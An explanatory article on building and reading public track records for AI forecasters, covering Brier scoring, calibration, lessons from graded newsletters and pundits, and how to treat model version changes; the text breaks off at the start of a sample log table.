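# Public Track Records for AI Forecasters and Advisers

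## What a forecasting track record is and how forecasts are scored

AI systems now give probabilities for future events, such as a central bank cutting interest rates at its next meeting, a ceasefire lasting until spring, or a company missing its sales target. Someone who receives the answer "80%" has to decide how much weight to give it, and the figure alone doesn't help them decide. A single outcome can't prove a forecast wrong unless the forecast was 0% or 100%. An 80% forecast looks right if the event happens, and if it doesn't, the forecaster's defenders can point out that the forecast left a one-in-five chance of that.

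A forecasting track record is a dated list of a forecaster's predictions with their outcomes and scores, including the failures. Researchers built such records for people long before they built them for machines. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began in the 1980s to collect checkable political and economic predictions from experts, then waited to see which came true. The experts did barely better than random guessing. Tetlock later found a small group with real skill and named them superforecasters, a word that now means people chosen for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

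The same method works for an AI forecaster, a system that gives probabilities for future events. Some are just a model, while others add a scaffold, meaning the prompts, search tools and code that developers wrap around a model to make it forecast. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) found that using a forecaster with a scaffold feels much like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive. An AI adviser gives recommendations or claims in prose, usually without probabilities. It is harder to score because somebody must first turn its advice into statements that can prove true or false.

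### Questions and their resolution

A forecast question needs an event, a deadline and a source that will settle the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, gives real examples in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. One is whether the Cleveland Federal Reserve's 30-year expected inflation rate will be higher on 28 September 2026 than it was a year earlier, with FRED, a public database of economic statistics, as the source. Another is whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties, with at least one death, between 2 June and 30 September 2025. Because the question requires a death, a clash that wounded a hundred soldiers and killed none would count as a "no".

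Resolution is the decision, by stated rules, on how a forecast question turned out. Anyone can resolve the inflation question by looking up two numbers and comparing them, but other questions require more judgment. The institute's examples include whether a human will set foot on Mars "by 2030", and unless the rules spell it out, two honest people could disagree about whether a landing in June 2030 counts. Such gaps matter most when money is at stake. In a later essay, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, constantly game their resolution criteria at the expense of anyone trying to use the prices as forecasts.

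### The Brier score, worked by hand

Once a question resolves, the record keeper writes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome. Lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is certain and wrong every time.

Here are five invented forecasts from one AI forecaster.

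| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank cuts its rate in March | 80% | Yes (1) | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Ceasefire lasts until 1 May | 70% | Yes (1) | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Finance minister leaves office by June | 30% | No (0) | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Dock workers strike before July | 60% | No (0) | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Company reports higher annual sales | 90% | Yes (1) | 0.1 | 0.01 |

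The squared gaps add up to 0.59, so their average over the five questions is 0.118. By comparison, someone who knows nothing and answers 50% every time has a gap of 0.5 on every question, whatever happens, and so always scores 0.5 squared, or 0.25. An AI forecaster with a score above 0.25 has done worse than someone who always answers 50%.

Because the formula squares the gaps, large misses dominate the score. The strike alone contributes 0.36 of the 0.59 total. With only five events, a single different outcome can make a forecaster who looks skilled look useless. If the company's sales had fallen, the 90% forecast would have added 0.81 instead of 0.01, raising the average to 0.278, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout.

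Scoring below 0.25 is also easier on some lists of questions than on others. If a list asks about 100 unlikely events and ten of them happen, someone who answers 10% to every question scores 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular event. A Brier score therefore means little to a reader who cannot see the questions.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To check it, the record keeper groups forecasts at or near the same probability and counts how many of the events happened. This is the part of a track record most directly useful to someone deciding how far to trust an 80% forecast. If 40 of the last 50 events an AI forecaster put at 80% happened, that person can take its next 80% on a similar question roughly at face value. If only 30 did, the forecaster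 is overconfident, and a sensible reader would treat its 80% as closer to 60%. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, lists overconfidence among the flaws of current AI forecasters, along with occasional failures to apply probability correctly.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. If 50 of 100 questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who gives 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated. So is a second forecaster who gives 80% to half of the questions, where 40 of the 50 events happen, and 20% to the other half, where 10 of the 50 do. The first earns a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.16, because the second could tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

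### Who keeps the records

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs the best-known open contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. Metaculus (2026) describes new topical questions each week and $5,000 in prizes. Its FutureEval project covers AI systems, with a leaderboard of models, tournaments for bots and human results for comparison. The stated aim in Metaculus' *FutureEval* is to "ground hype in data". Metaculus also sells tournaments and the services of its professional forecasters, so its records also advertise its business.

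The Forecasting Research Institute keeps a track record called ForecastBench, an ongoing test that scores AI forecasters and superforecasters on the same scale. The institute wants to publish a measurement of how AI forecasters compare with the best human forecasters and how fast the gap is changing.

A high place on a public leaderboard is strong advertising for companies that build specialised AI forecasters, such as FutureSearch, Mantic, Preseen and Cassi AI. Their private claims are harder to use as evidence. One founder told Alexander that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes it, but outsiders have no list of the bets and can't know how many other people tried something similar and lost their money. Good Judgment has the opposite incentive because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, and its *Not So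 Fast* argues against the view that machines have caught up.

Independent graders have no forecasts to sell, though they do want readers. One of them, the website AI Forecast Ledger, keeps a public record of forecasters. Its news feed, *The Wire* (2026), links every item to an archived copy of the source, so later edits to the original cannot change the evidence. Journalists sometimes grade a single company's forecasts. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) tested for Fortune magazine the startup Samaya's claim to forecast company earnings better than Wall Street's analysts. Samaya's system won 40 times out of 50. Coin flips would do that well about once in 80,000 tries, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But it may not show much skill, because if most of the 50 companies earned more than the analysts expected, a crude rule that added a little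 to every analyst estimate would also have won most of the comparisons.

### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The best AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions about whether a stated event will happen by a stated date. Agence France-Presse reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won it. In the spring Cup, people had taken the top two places and Preseen's system the third. On ForecastBench, where constant 50-50 answers earn 50, Harford reports 68.8 for the best specialised systems and 68.9 for the typical superforecaster. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found Metaculus's professionals ahead of the best bots by a margin too small to distinguish from zero. Alexander estimates that general models such as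 ChatGPT and Claude trail the specialised systems by about six months. AI forecasters are weaker on conditional questions, which concern what will follow if something else happens first, and the experts Alexander consulted still rank them below top superforecasters there. De Neufville warns that recent tournament results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. Good Judgment objects that nobody has established whether the top-ranked systems forecast independently or largely repackage market prices.

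### How a track record differs from a benchmark

Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. A tester can run the whole set overnight and run it again the next week, but the answers may have been in a model's training data. A live forecast avoids this problem because the keeper records it before anyone knows the outcome. As Harford puts it, one way to evaluate an AI system is to pose a question "to which nobody — yet — knows the answer".

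A forecast about 2030 can't be scored until 2030, and by then the developers will have replaced the system that made it, probably several times. Each question also becomes useless as a test once its outcome is public, so the questions keep changing, and forecasters who answered different ones are hard to compare. Harford notes, for example, that it is easier to forecast whether Scotland will be independent by the end of October than whether Vladimir Putin will still be president of Russia at the end of 2030.

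The larger difference is that luck affects forecast scores. A correct answer on a mathematics test always earns its marks, but an excellent forecast can score badly. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 95%. If the event happens, the first scores 0.04 and the second 0.0025. If it doesn't, they score 0.64 and 0.9025. Their expected scores are 0.16 and about 0.18, and lower is better, so the first forecaster will do better over a long run. On any single question like this, though, the overconfident forecaster has an 80% chance of scoring better.

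Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, before the year ended. AI did solve one, so the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. But even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so this miss alone is weak evidence of a fault. Alexander puts more weight on forecasters having underestimated, year after year, how fast AI would advance. A run of misses in the same direction is much harder to blame on bad luck. Some experts in the field still deny that there is a problem to explain.

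### The work of building a record

Anyone who sets out to build a record that can bear this kind of weight has seven jobs, in this order.

1. Log each forecast with its date, the exact wording of the question and the version of the system that produced it. No later step can rescue a forecast that somebody wrote down after the event.
2. Grade it, which means resolving the question by the rules that came with it. For an AI adviser the grader must first extract claims definite enough to resolve.
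3. Score the results, and score a baseline on the same questions. A baseline is a simple rule or public source, such as a market price, that a forecaster must beat to show skill.
4. Keep the failures in, including the forecasts of systems that their makers have since withdrawn.
5. Test for luck. Five forecasts, as the worked example showed, can change their verdict with one event, and the keeper has to work out how many would be enough.
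6. Display the record so that a reader who has never heard of a Brier score can still see how often the forecaster's 80% came true, and over how many questions.
7. Decide how far to trust the system on the question at hand, which may differ in subject, in time span or in kind from everything in the record.

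## What happened when newsletters and pundits were scored

Several researchers have worked through most of this list for people who publish predictions, including newsletter writers, stock market commentators and political experts. The people they scored mostly did worse than a simple rule anyone could have followed. The researchers had to decide how to handle dates, benchmarks and half-right forecasts, as anyone scoring an AI system must, and some of those decisions changed the results a lot.

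### Newsletters against a plain mix of stocks and cash

Some investment newsletters tell readers how to divide their money between stocks and cash. This advice is easy to score, because a researcher can follow it with imaginary money and see how much they end up with. Graham and Harvey (1994), in *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations*, did this for 237 newsletter strategies between June 1980 and December 1992. According to the investment researcher Steve LeCompte in *Classic Papers*, their data came from the Hulbert Financial Digest, a service that rated newsletters.

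The data were unusually good because the source dated each recommendation by the day the letter arrived in the mail, regardless of the date the publisher had printed on it, and kept the records of newsletters that closed. Only 13 of the 237 newsletters lasted the whole period. A developer who holds the only copy of an AI system's forecasts can't offer comparable evidence of when each forecast was made.

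Graham and Harvey used each newsletter's last recommendation of the month. When a newsletter made no new recommendation, they assumed its old advice still stood unless the writer had explicitly withdrawn it. They also charged each strategy 1% for moving all its money into stocks and out again. Anyone grading an AI adviser faces the same question about old advice. If the AI told someone in March to put off buying a house, and that person never asked again, the grader has to decide whether the advice still counts in June.

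A portfolio spread equally across all the newsletters earned 11.3% a year before trading costs, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, earned 15.9%. Comparing only these returns would be unfair to the newsletters, because they kept a lot of money in cash and the value of their portfolio swung only about half as much as the index. An investor could have had equally small swings without any advice by keeping roughly half the money in the index and half in cash.

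Graham and Harvey compared each strategy with its own benchmark, a fixed mix of the index and cash that had the same volatility (the size of the typical swings in return) over the same months. By this measure, the portfolio of all newsletters fell short by 1.5 percentage points a year rather than 4.6, and 200 of the 237 strategies did worse than their benchmarks. When the researchers instead scaled every strategy up to the volatility of the index, 183 fell short.

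Easy questions lower an AI forecaster's Brier score, roughly as holding cash reduced the swings in the newsletters' returns. A simple rule that answers the same questions can serve as the benchmark, as the matching mix of stocks and cash did for the newsletters.

Two other results from Graham and Harvey show how useless advice can look good. About 58% of the strategies tended to raise their share of stocks before the market went up, but 53% also tended to raise it before the market went down. A combined forecast from all the newsletters had the right direction in 62.7% of months, but it never pointed down, so always predicting a rise would have been right exactly as often.

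Publishers could also enter more than one strategy. The newsletter writer Bob Nurock had seven in the database. One was among the best, returning 22.5% a year from 1980, while another lost 11.8% a year. AI companies run many models and scaffolds, so a record needs to list all of a company's entries next to the one it advertises.

### Whether good records last

Graham and Harvey found that a strategy's past results help predict its future ones, but mainly when the results are bad. A strategy that beat the index at equal volatility one year had a 37.3% chance of beating it again the next, while one that lost to the index had a 67.6% chance of losing again.

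Strategies that lost one year had a 67.6% chance of losing again the next, so 32.4% of them won, almost the same rate as for the previous year's winners. Most strategies lost in most years, whatever their earlier results. Longer runs were more predictive. After four winning years in a row, 54.5% won again, compared with 23.8% after four losing years. But winning runs were rare, and the researchers counted only 30 cases of three winning years in a row, against 168 of three losing years.

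Three years later, Graham and Harvey were more hopeful about winners. *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters* (1997) examined 326 strategies from 1983 to 1995. As a group, the newsletters again had no special information about the market's direction, but those whose recent calls on it had been correct "may provide valuable information about future returns". Even in the good years at the end of the sample, from December 1990 to December 1995, the average newsletter returned only 12.6% a year, against 16% for a steady mix of 70% stocks and 30% Treasury bills, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsletter Writers*. The best newsletter beat that mix by 3.5 points a year, and the worst trailed it by 20.7.

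Newsletters that pick individual stocks haven't shown the same hot streaks. *Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data* (Metrick 1998) tested the complete recommendations of 153 newsletters over 17 years and found no significant evidence of skill. Some had superb records, but no more than luck would produce in a group that size. If 153 people with no skill each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about five would beat it five years in a row. Buying what past winners recommended didn't pay either, and the journal version (Metrick 1999) reported no short-run "hot hands".

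Market timing and stock picking are different skills, so Metrick's result makes the 1997 finding harder to rely on but doesn't refute it. A newsletter's good returns can also persist without reflecting skill. Jaffe and Mahoney (1999), in *The performance of investment newsletters*, found modest signs that newsletters with good past raw returns went on to have good future ones. CXO Advisory, LeCompte's research firm, notes in a summary of newsletter research that the effect disappears against a benchmark of similar stocks, and suggests that it comes from investing style. A newsletter that mostly recommends small, fast-growing companies will appear skilled for as long as such companies do well. Similarly, an AI forecaster that leans towards predicting no change can score very well in a quiet year.

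Metrick also acknowledged that the data gave little information about any one newsletter. In *Performance Evaluation in Financial Economics*, Metrick (2002) gives the example of a portfolio of 100 stocks followed for ten years. Even then, the plausible range for its yearly performance against a benchmark is about 12 percentage points wide. Metrick concluded that the data could support strong statements only about the average of all the newsletters. Someone comparing 20 AI systems on a leaderboard may likewise be able to draw firm conclusions about AI forecasters in general but learn very little about which one to buy.

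### Grading commentators by what they said

Most advice comes as statements, without a portfolio to score. Between 2005 and 2012, CXO Advisory collected 6,582 public forecasts for the US stock market by 68 commentators and marked each one right or wrong. Some of the forecasts came from archives going back to 1998. CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades* (2026) reports a final accuracy of 46.9%, or 47.4% if each commentator is weighted equally.

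The grading followed four main rules.

- Leave out forecasts that are too vague to grade, and those with conditions that depend on anything besides stock returns.
- Grade each forecast over the period it names. If it names none, use a period that matches how often the guru comments, such as a week or a month.
- Detrend the forecast, which means comparing the market's return with its normal return for that period. CXO Advisory takes the normal return to be about 0.6% for a month, 4% for six months and 8% for a year.
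- If part of a forecast came true and part did not, count it once as right and once as wrong.

Detrending matters because stocks usually go up, so without it a guru who was always optimistic would get credit for the market's normal growth. If a guru is optimistic about the next six months and the market rises by 1%, CXO Advisory marks the call wrong, because an ordinary six months would have brought 4%. The drawback is that "47% right" doesn't mean what most readers would assume.

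Leaving vague forecasts out of the score is sensible, but it rewards hedging. A pundit who makes ten clear forecasts and gets five right scores 50%, but would score 100% if the five wrong ones had been too vague to grade. AI advisers are good at hedging, so a grader should publish the number of answers too vague to grade alongside the score for the rest.

Kiplinger's *Which Market Gurus Get It Right the Most?* reports that LeCompte gathered all the forecasts alone. One person is likely to grade more consistently than a crowd, but their standards can still drift. The overall share of correct forecasts fell from 50.0% at the end of 2002 to 45.5% at the end of 2006, and CXO Advisory offers stricter grading as one possible reason. Another is that gurus often entered the sample after a lucky start had brought them media attention. To check for drift, a record keeper can periodically regrade a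 sample of old forecasts without looking at the original grades.

The gurus disputed their grades, sometimes with good arguments. One dispute concerned a commentary time-stamped 7:38 p.m. in Japan on 24 February 2009, which was early morning in New York. CXO Advisory measures returns from the market's close on the day of publication, so it ignored that day's trading, and it conceded that this left "some looseness". A log of AI forecasts avoids this kind of dispute if it records times to the minute, in one time zone.

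In May 2009 another guru, Tim Wood, asked the firm to take down its review of his public forecasts. LeCompte's *Reclama from Tim Wood* includes the firm's reply, which discusses how public forecasts may differ from those that subscribers pay for and why testimonials from happy customers are a biased sample. The firm kept Wood in the record, and its final report lists his score as 43.8% on 182 forecasts. AI companies can similarly complain that a tester used the free version and that the paid one is better. The tester should then test the paid version too and leave the first result up.

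### The rule that always says "up"

CXO Advisory compared the gurus in its first series with a benchmark of 50%, the accuracy expected from a coin flip. Its newer series, for predictions made since 2022, uses a much better benchmark, a rule that predicts "stocks will go higher" on every date when a guru made a prediction. As of 2 December 2026, 42% of the gurus' 1,222 counted predictions were right, compared with 62% for the rule, graded in the same way on the same dates. Of the 21 gurus with at least 20 counted predictions, the minimum for a grade, only Ed Yardeni beat the rule, with 36 right out of 51.

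A score of 42% is slightly worse than a coin toss and 20 points below the rule's 62%. But the period included a strong market, which favored the rule, and on the same scale bearish calls were right only 23% of the time. Much of a guru's grade therefore depends on whether he or she was generally bullish or bearish. The table compares each guru's score with an average of the 62% and 23%, weighted by how often that guru was bullish or bearish.

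| Guru | Counted calls | Share bullish | Expected from mood alone | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Yardeni | 51 | 78% | 53% | 71% |
| Gary Kaltbaum | 139 | 49% | 42% | 42% |
| Tom Lee | 74 | 93% | 59% | 43% |
| Lance Roberts | 40 | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Jeremy Grantham | 52 | 0% | 23% | 19% |

Lee and Roberts both have a D from CXO Advisory, but for opposite reasons that a single percentage doesn't show. Lee was almost always bullish in a market that favoured bulls, yet he got far fewer calls right than a bull should have. Roberts was mostly bearish, which lowered his score a lot, but he was right more often than bears usually were. The comparison is rough, since the 62% and 23% are averages over everyone's dates and Roberts's advantage amounts to four calls out of 40.

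Eight gurus have grades in both the old series and the new one. Six of them did worse in the new series, and most of those who had been near the bottom stayed there. Their low grades could reflect a lasting lack of skill or lasting pessimism. CXO Advisory saw a related effect when the market fell in 2008 and 2009. It expected the grades of "stuck bears" to rise and those of "stuck bulls" to fall, and found both groups drifting towards the middle.

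AI systems have similar biases. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked language models to forecast the returns of individual stocks from their past returns. The models predicted that recent trends would continue, although individual stocks tend to reverse, and their forecasts were too optimistic overall. An optimistic model would have scored well on CXO Advisory's recent questions even with no information about them.

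LeCompte has begun to test AI systems on the market directly. In mid-July 2026, he asked Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini to project the level of the S&P 500 at the end of each month from July 2026 to June 2027 (LeCompte, 2026, *AI Panel S&P 500 Index Projections*). The 60 projections are nowhere near 60 separate tests, because if the market crashes in October and stays down, nearly all of the later ones will be wrong together. The original gurus' records had the same weakness, since many of them published weekly forecasts covering the next several months, and CXO Advisory lists it among the faults of its method.

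### Giving some forecasts more weight

In its grades, CXO Advisory gave equal weight to "Stocks will wobble this week" and "the index will fall by a fifth within a year." In *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues weighted each forecast in the same data by the product of two factors.

Each forecast's weight is the product of two numbers. The first depends on the horizon and is 0.25 for forecasts of up to a month or with no stated period, 0.5 for up to three months, 0.75 for up to nine months and 1 for anything longer. The second is 1 for a specific forecast and 0.5 for a less specific one. A specific forecast for a year ahead therefore counts eight times as much as a less specific one for a week ahead (1 × 1 against 0.25 × 0.5). A guru's accuracy is the total weight of their correct forecasts divided by the total weight of all their forecasts.

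LeCompte's *Guru Re-grades* reports that these weights lowered the accuracy scores of 62% of the gurus and moved the average guru 4.6 places in the ranking. Peter Eliades rose from 63rd to 34th, James Oberweis fell from 5th to 18th, and John Buckingham rose from 11th to 1st. Buckingham's unweighted score was 58.8%, or 10 right out of 17, and the weights raised it to 78.7% because his correct calls tended to be long-range and specific.

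Weighting forecasts makes sense because a forecast that would change what someone does is worth more than one that would not. But the researchers chose the weights, and another reasonable set would have put someone else first. Weighting also shrinks the effective sample, because a few heavily weighted forecasts largely determine the score, and 17 forecasts was already below CXO Advisory's own rule of thumb of about 20. Anyone who wants to weight an AI system's forecasts should fix the weights before the outcomes are known and publish the unweighted score next to the weighted one.

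The researchers wrote a program to score the forecasts rather than reading them all. It looked for keywords, such as "soon" for a very short horizon, and gave the lowest weights to any forecast in which it found none. They tuned the keywords by hand on 14 gurus and then ran the program on all 68. Its accuracy scores came within about 8% of the hand-made ones on average, but that figure is for the same 14 gurus, so it probably understates the program's error on the rest. Two-thirds of all the forecasts got the lowest horizon weight, and some of those surely had a longer horizon, expressed in words that weren't on the keyword list. A language model would interpret the forecasts better than a keyword list, but it too needs testing on forecasts that weren't used to set it up.

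Bailey and colleagues also tried to account for how many forecasts each guru had made, but their method was wrong. They divided each guru's accuracy by the number of forecasts, which penalises a long record, when a long record ought to make a good score more believable. Mike Paulenoff, with 20% accuracy on 12 forecasts, gets 1.67 on this measure, while Ken Fisher, with 62.8% on 120 forecasts, gets 0.52. The paper's overall conclusion, that most of the gurus did no better than chance, is more cautious than the ranking.

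Even the number of forecasts differed, with 6,627 in their data and 6,582 in CXO Advisory's. LeCompte traced the difference to four gurus, which was possible only because both sides had published a count for each guru. The extra 45 forecasts hardly affect the result.

### Political experts and the choice of questions

Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, collected some 28,000 predictions over many years from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). Each question had a short list of possible answers, for example that inflation would rise, fall or stay the same.

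CXO Advisory at first compared forecasts only with a coin flip. Tetlock compared experts with random guessing (which Gardner and Tetlock call the dart-throwing chimpanzee), simple rules that always predicted more of the same, and formal statistical models, which were the hardest to beat. The average expert barely beat random guessing, did slightly worse than the simple rules, and did much worse than the models.

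In *The Annual Business Week Stock Market Forecasts*, LeCompte compared the magazine's expert forecasts for 1997 to 2008 with a mechanical extension of the existing trend. The experts' forecasts missed the S&P 500 by 18.4% on average, and the trend extension missed it by 14.8%.

Answering 50-50 to every question on ForecastBench is equivalent to Tetlock's "chimp" baseline. His results suggest that beating this baseline is the least informative of the three comparisons for an AI forecaster.

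The average also hid a difference between two kinds of expert. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea and often declared things certain or impossible. They did much worse than the chimp. The other group, the foxes, drew on many sources and expressed more doubt, and they beat the chimp and sometimes the simple rules. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that later work with superforecasters put the old results "in a new light", because it suggested that researchers could spot and cultivate talent. A judgment about the average AI system may become outdated in the same way.

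The economist Bryan Caplan admired Tetlock's book but objected to its questions. On the blog Econlib (2007), he wrote that they were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock had deliberately avoided what he called "dumb questions", on which knowledge shows most clearly. Asked whether France will still be a member of the European Union next month, an expert will do very well, while a chimp choosing between two buttons will be right half the time. Tetlock's questions were also easier for the chimp because someone who knew the subject had already narrowed the possible outcomes to a few sensible answers.

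Caplan has a point that the study shows experts add little on questions that informed people argue about, not that they know no more than a chimp. But Tetlock's choice of questions was reasonable for someone deciding whose opinion to pay for, because people don't hire consultants to answer easy questions, such as whether France will stay in the European Union next month. The choice of questions can also reverse a headline about AI systems, so the keeper of a record should describe how the questions were chosen and, ideally, let someone with no stake in the result choose them.

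Tetlock's experts were anonymous, which probably helped him recruit them but meant that readers could not use the results to pick an expert. A record of unnamed AI systems could likewise support only general conclusions like Tetlock's.

### A report that grades itself

The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the AI field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade in the next edition. According to State of AI Report (2026), they have graded 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials.

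A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed on a specific condition. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* describes a recent prediction that opposition to data centres would become an issue in American campaigns and would affect the 2026 election results. The first half came true, but the writers marked the prediction a partial because it had also called for the second.

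That seems fair, but there are other ways to treat a half-right forecast, and the people in the studies above used some of them. The table applies four rules to the same 69 verdicts.

| Treatment of the 13 partials | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as misses | 33 of 69 | 48% |
| Count each as one right and one wrong, as CXO Advisory does with mixed forecasts | 46 of 82 | 56% |
| Give half credit | 39.5 of 69 | 57% |
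| Count everything that wasn't wrong as correct, as Bailey and colleagues did in one tally | 46 of 69 | 67% |

The same record can be reported as "67% accurate" or "48% accurate" depending on how partials are counted, and a reader who sees only one figure can't guess the other. The choice matters more as partials become more common. They made up 8 of the 59 predictions through the 2024 edition and 5 of the ten in the 2025 edition. Only 2 of those ten were hits, so the 2025 edition scores 20% under the strict rule and 45% with half credit for partials.

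The forecasters graded their own predictions, and they advise readers to treat the partial grades "with appropriate suspicion". To earn trust, they never edit a prediction after publication, don't quietly revise verdicts, and print a reason for every grade so that readers can disagree with it. An AI company that grades its own system should do at least this much. For a stricter check, it could have outsiders grade a sample of forecasts without knowing who made them, then publish how often their grades matched its own.

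They are also strict about deadlines. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. Such a verdict should stand, because a forecaster with no deadline will eventually be right about almost anything.

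The writers argue that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of their predictions are about unlikely events, such as a particular takeover collapsing within the year. They are right, but they haven't offered another benchmark. Under the strict rule, someone who answered "no" to all 69 predictions would have been right 36 times, or 52%, slightly more often than the report, which was right 33 times. The report could still have skill, because 33 correct predictions would be an extraordinary result if the typical one really had a one-in-five chance of coming true.

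The predictions came without probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the writers were too cautious or overconfident. The 33 hits out of 69 would mean they were too cautious if they had given each prediction a 30% chance, and overconfident if they had given each one 80%.

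## Recording an AI system's forecasts before the outcome is known

The State of AI Report's predictions have a known source, but the source of an AI system's forecast is harder to identify. A developer can change the model, prompt or search tool overnight without changing the product's name, and vendors replace their models every few months. The keeper of a record therefore has to decide what counts as one forecaster before logging the first probability.

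### What counts as one forecaster

In spring 2026 Metaculus ran dozens of its own bots with the same prompt and named each after its parts. The bot metac-gpt-5-1-high+asknews, for example, combines OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model, a high setting for reasoning effort and the news search service AskNews. Metaculus scores bots relative to the field, with 0 as the average. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 on high effort and 6.5 without it, while the older GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 on high effort. The margins of error overlap, so some of the difference could be luck, but these scores don't support assuming that the newer model forecasts better.

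Metaculus's in-house bots were simple, and the best of them finished 18th. GreeneiBot2, which won the full tournament, ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined multiple forecasts. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, provided the model is already strong.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' forecasts of all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, varying web search and the prompt separately. Each match had three possible outcomes (home win, draw, away win), so the Brier score ran from 0 to 2. Web search improved the average from 0.535 to 0.512. Whether the prompt asked for the scoreline or the probabilities first made no measurable difference to accuracy. No two models differed significantly, though 104 matches are too few to detect small gaps.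 Models with access to search used it in only 84.5% of their forecasts, and one used it less than half the time, so "with search" is an incomplete description of what a system did.

In a track record, a forecaster is a particular version of a model together with its settings, prompt, tools and code. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) pairs each of five models with each of six scaffolds to separate what each contributes, so by this definition its experiment has thirty forecasters.

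Correcting a typo in an AI forecaster's prompt does not necessarily make it a new forecaster. To check, a developer can run the old and new set-ups on the same open questions. Because language models give slightly different answers each time, the developer should also run the old set-up twice. If the new answers differ from the old ones by no more than the two old runs differ from each other, the change is probably too small to matter.

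### When the version changes

Suppose a service made 800 forecasts with an old model, averaging a Brier score of 0.14, and then 100 with a new model, averaging 0.20. The record keeper can start a new record, keep a single record for the whole service, or link the two versions' records and mark where the model changed.

With a new record for each release, a user sees a score of 0.20 over 100 forecasts. The major advantage of this policy is that all 100 came from the system the user would be consulting, but the sample is small and starts at zero with every release. A submission to ForecastBench takes 50 days to reach the main leaderboard, so a model that its vendor replaces after four months would be unranked there for more than a third of that time. A developer can also discard a bad record by renaming the same system "version 2".

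With one record for the service, the user sees an average of 0.147 over 900 forecasts. That average helps someone choosing a supplier for several years, because it reflects how well the company has handled its upgrades. It is of very little use for judging next week's forecasts, since eight-ninths of the record comes from a model the service no longer uses. Blended records are common. Metaculus encourages newcomers to enter an early version of their bot and improve it during the tournament, so a season's score can cover several systems. The top system on ForecastBench in July 2026 came from Cassi AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that Cassi had refined how it gathers and combines information since January, but the institute still discussed the entry as one system.

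With chaining, the user sees 0.14, a marked break, and then 0.20. Investment firms have long had rules for this, because managers who change firms would like to bring their old returns with them. Under the Global Investment Performance Standards, which firms follow voluntarily when presenting their results, the new firm can link the two records only if it meets certain conditions. Guidance that applied until 2019, in GIPS Standards' *Q & A Database*, required that substantially all the decision makers move too, that their decision process stay intact and independent, and that the new firm have documents to support the figures. According to GIPS Standards, most cases don't meet the conditions, and the firm can then present the old record only as supplemental information.

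One current question in the database concerns a manager who made every investment decision at one firm, then moved to another without the research department or trading desk. The GIPS Standards leave the new firm to determine whether the manager alone counts as substantially all of the decision makers. A model that moves to a new scaffold is in much the same position. If the model changes and the scaffold stays, the case for a single unbroken record is weaker, because the part that makes the decisions has been replaced.

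A marked break in the record can still mislead, because the new model may have faced harder questions. If the old model had also answered the last 100 questions and scored 0.22 on them, the new model would be the better forecaster despite its worse average. Developers should therefore run both versions on the same questions for a while. Upstream Tech's *New Model Version Rollout* describes a similar practice, in which the forecasting company sends customers release notes and the new model's scores on past data, then supplies the old and new models side by side.

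Tournament ranks are a poor substitute for this overlap. A Metaculus bot built on GPT-4o placed 4th in the third quarter of 2024, and Wilson and Bash report that it fell to 17th and 44th in the next two quarters. Its prompt had barely changed, so the fall reflects changes in its competitors more than in the bot.

The best policy is to log every version separately and publish the chained record, with the service's overall average beneath it. A record keeper can merge separate records later, but can't split a merged one if the log doesn't show which version made each forecast.

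### What to write down

The table shows an invented log entry.

| Field | Entry |
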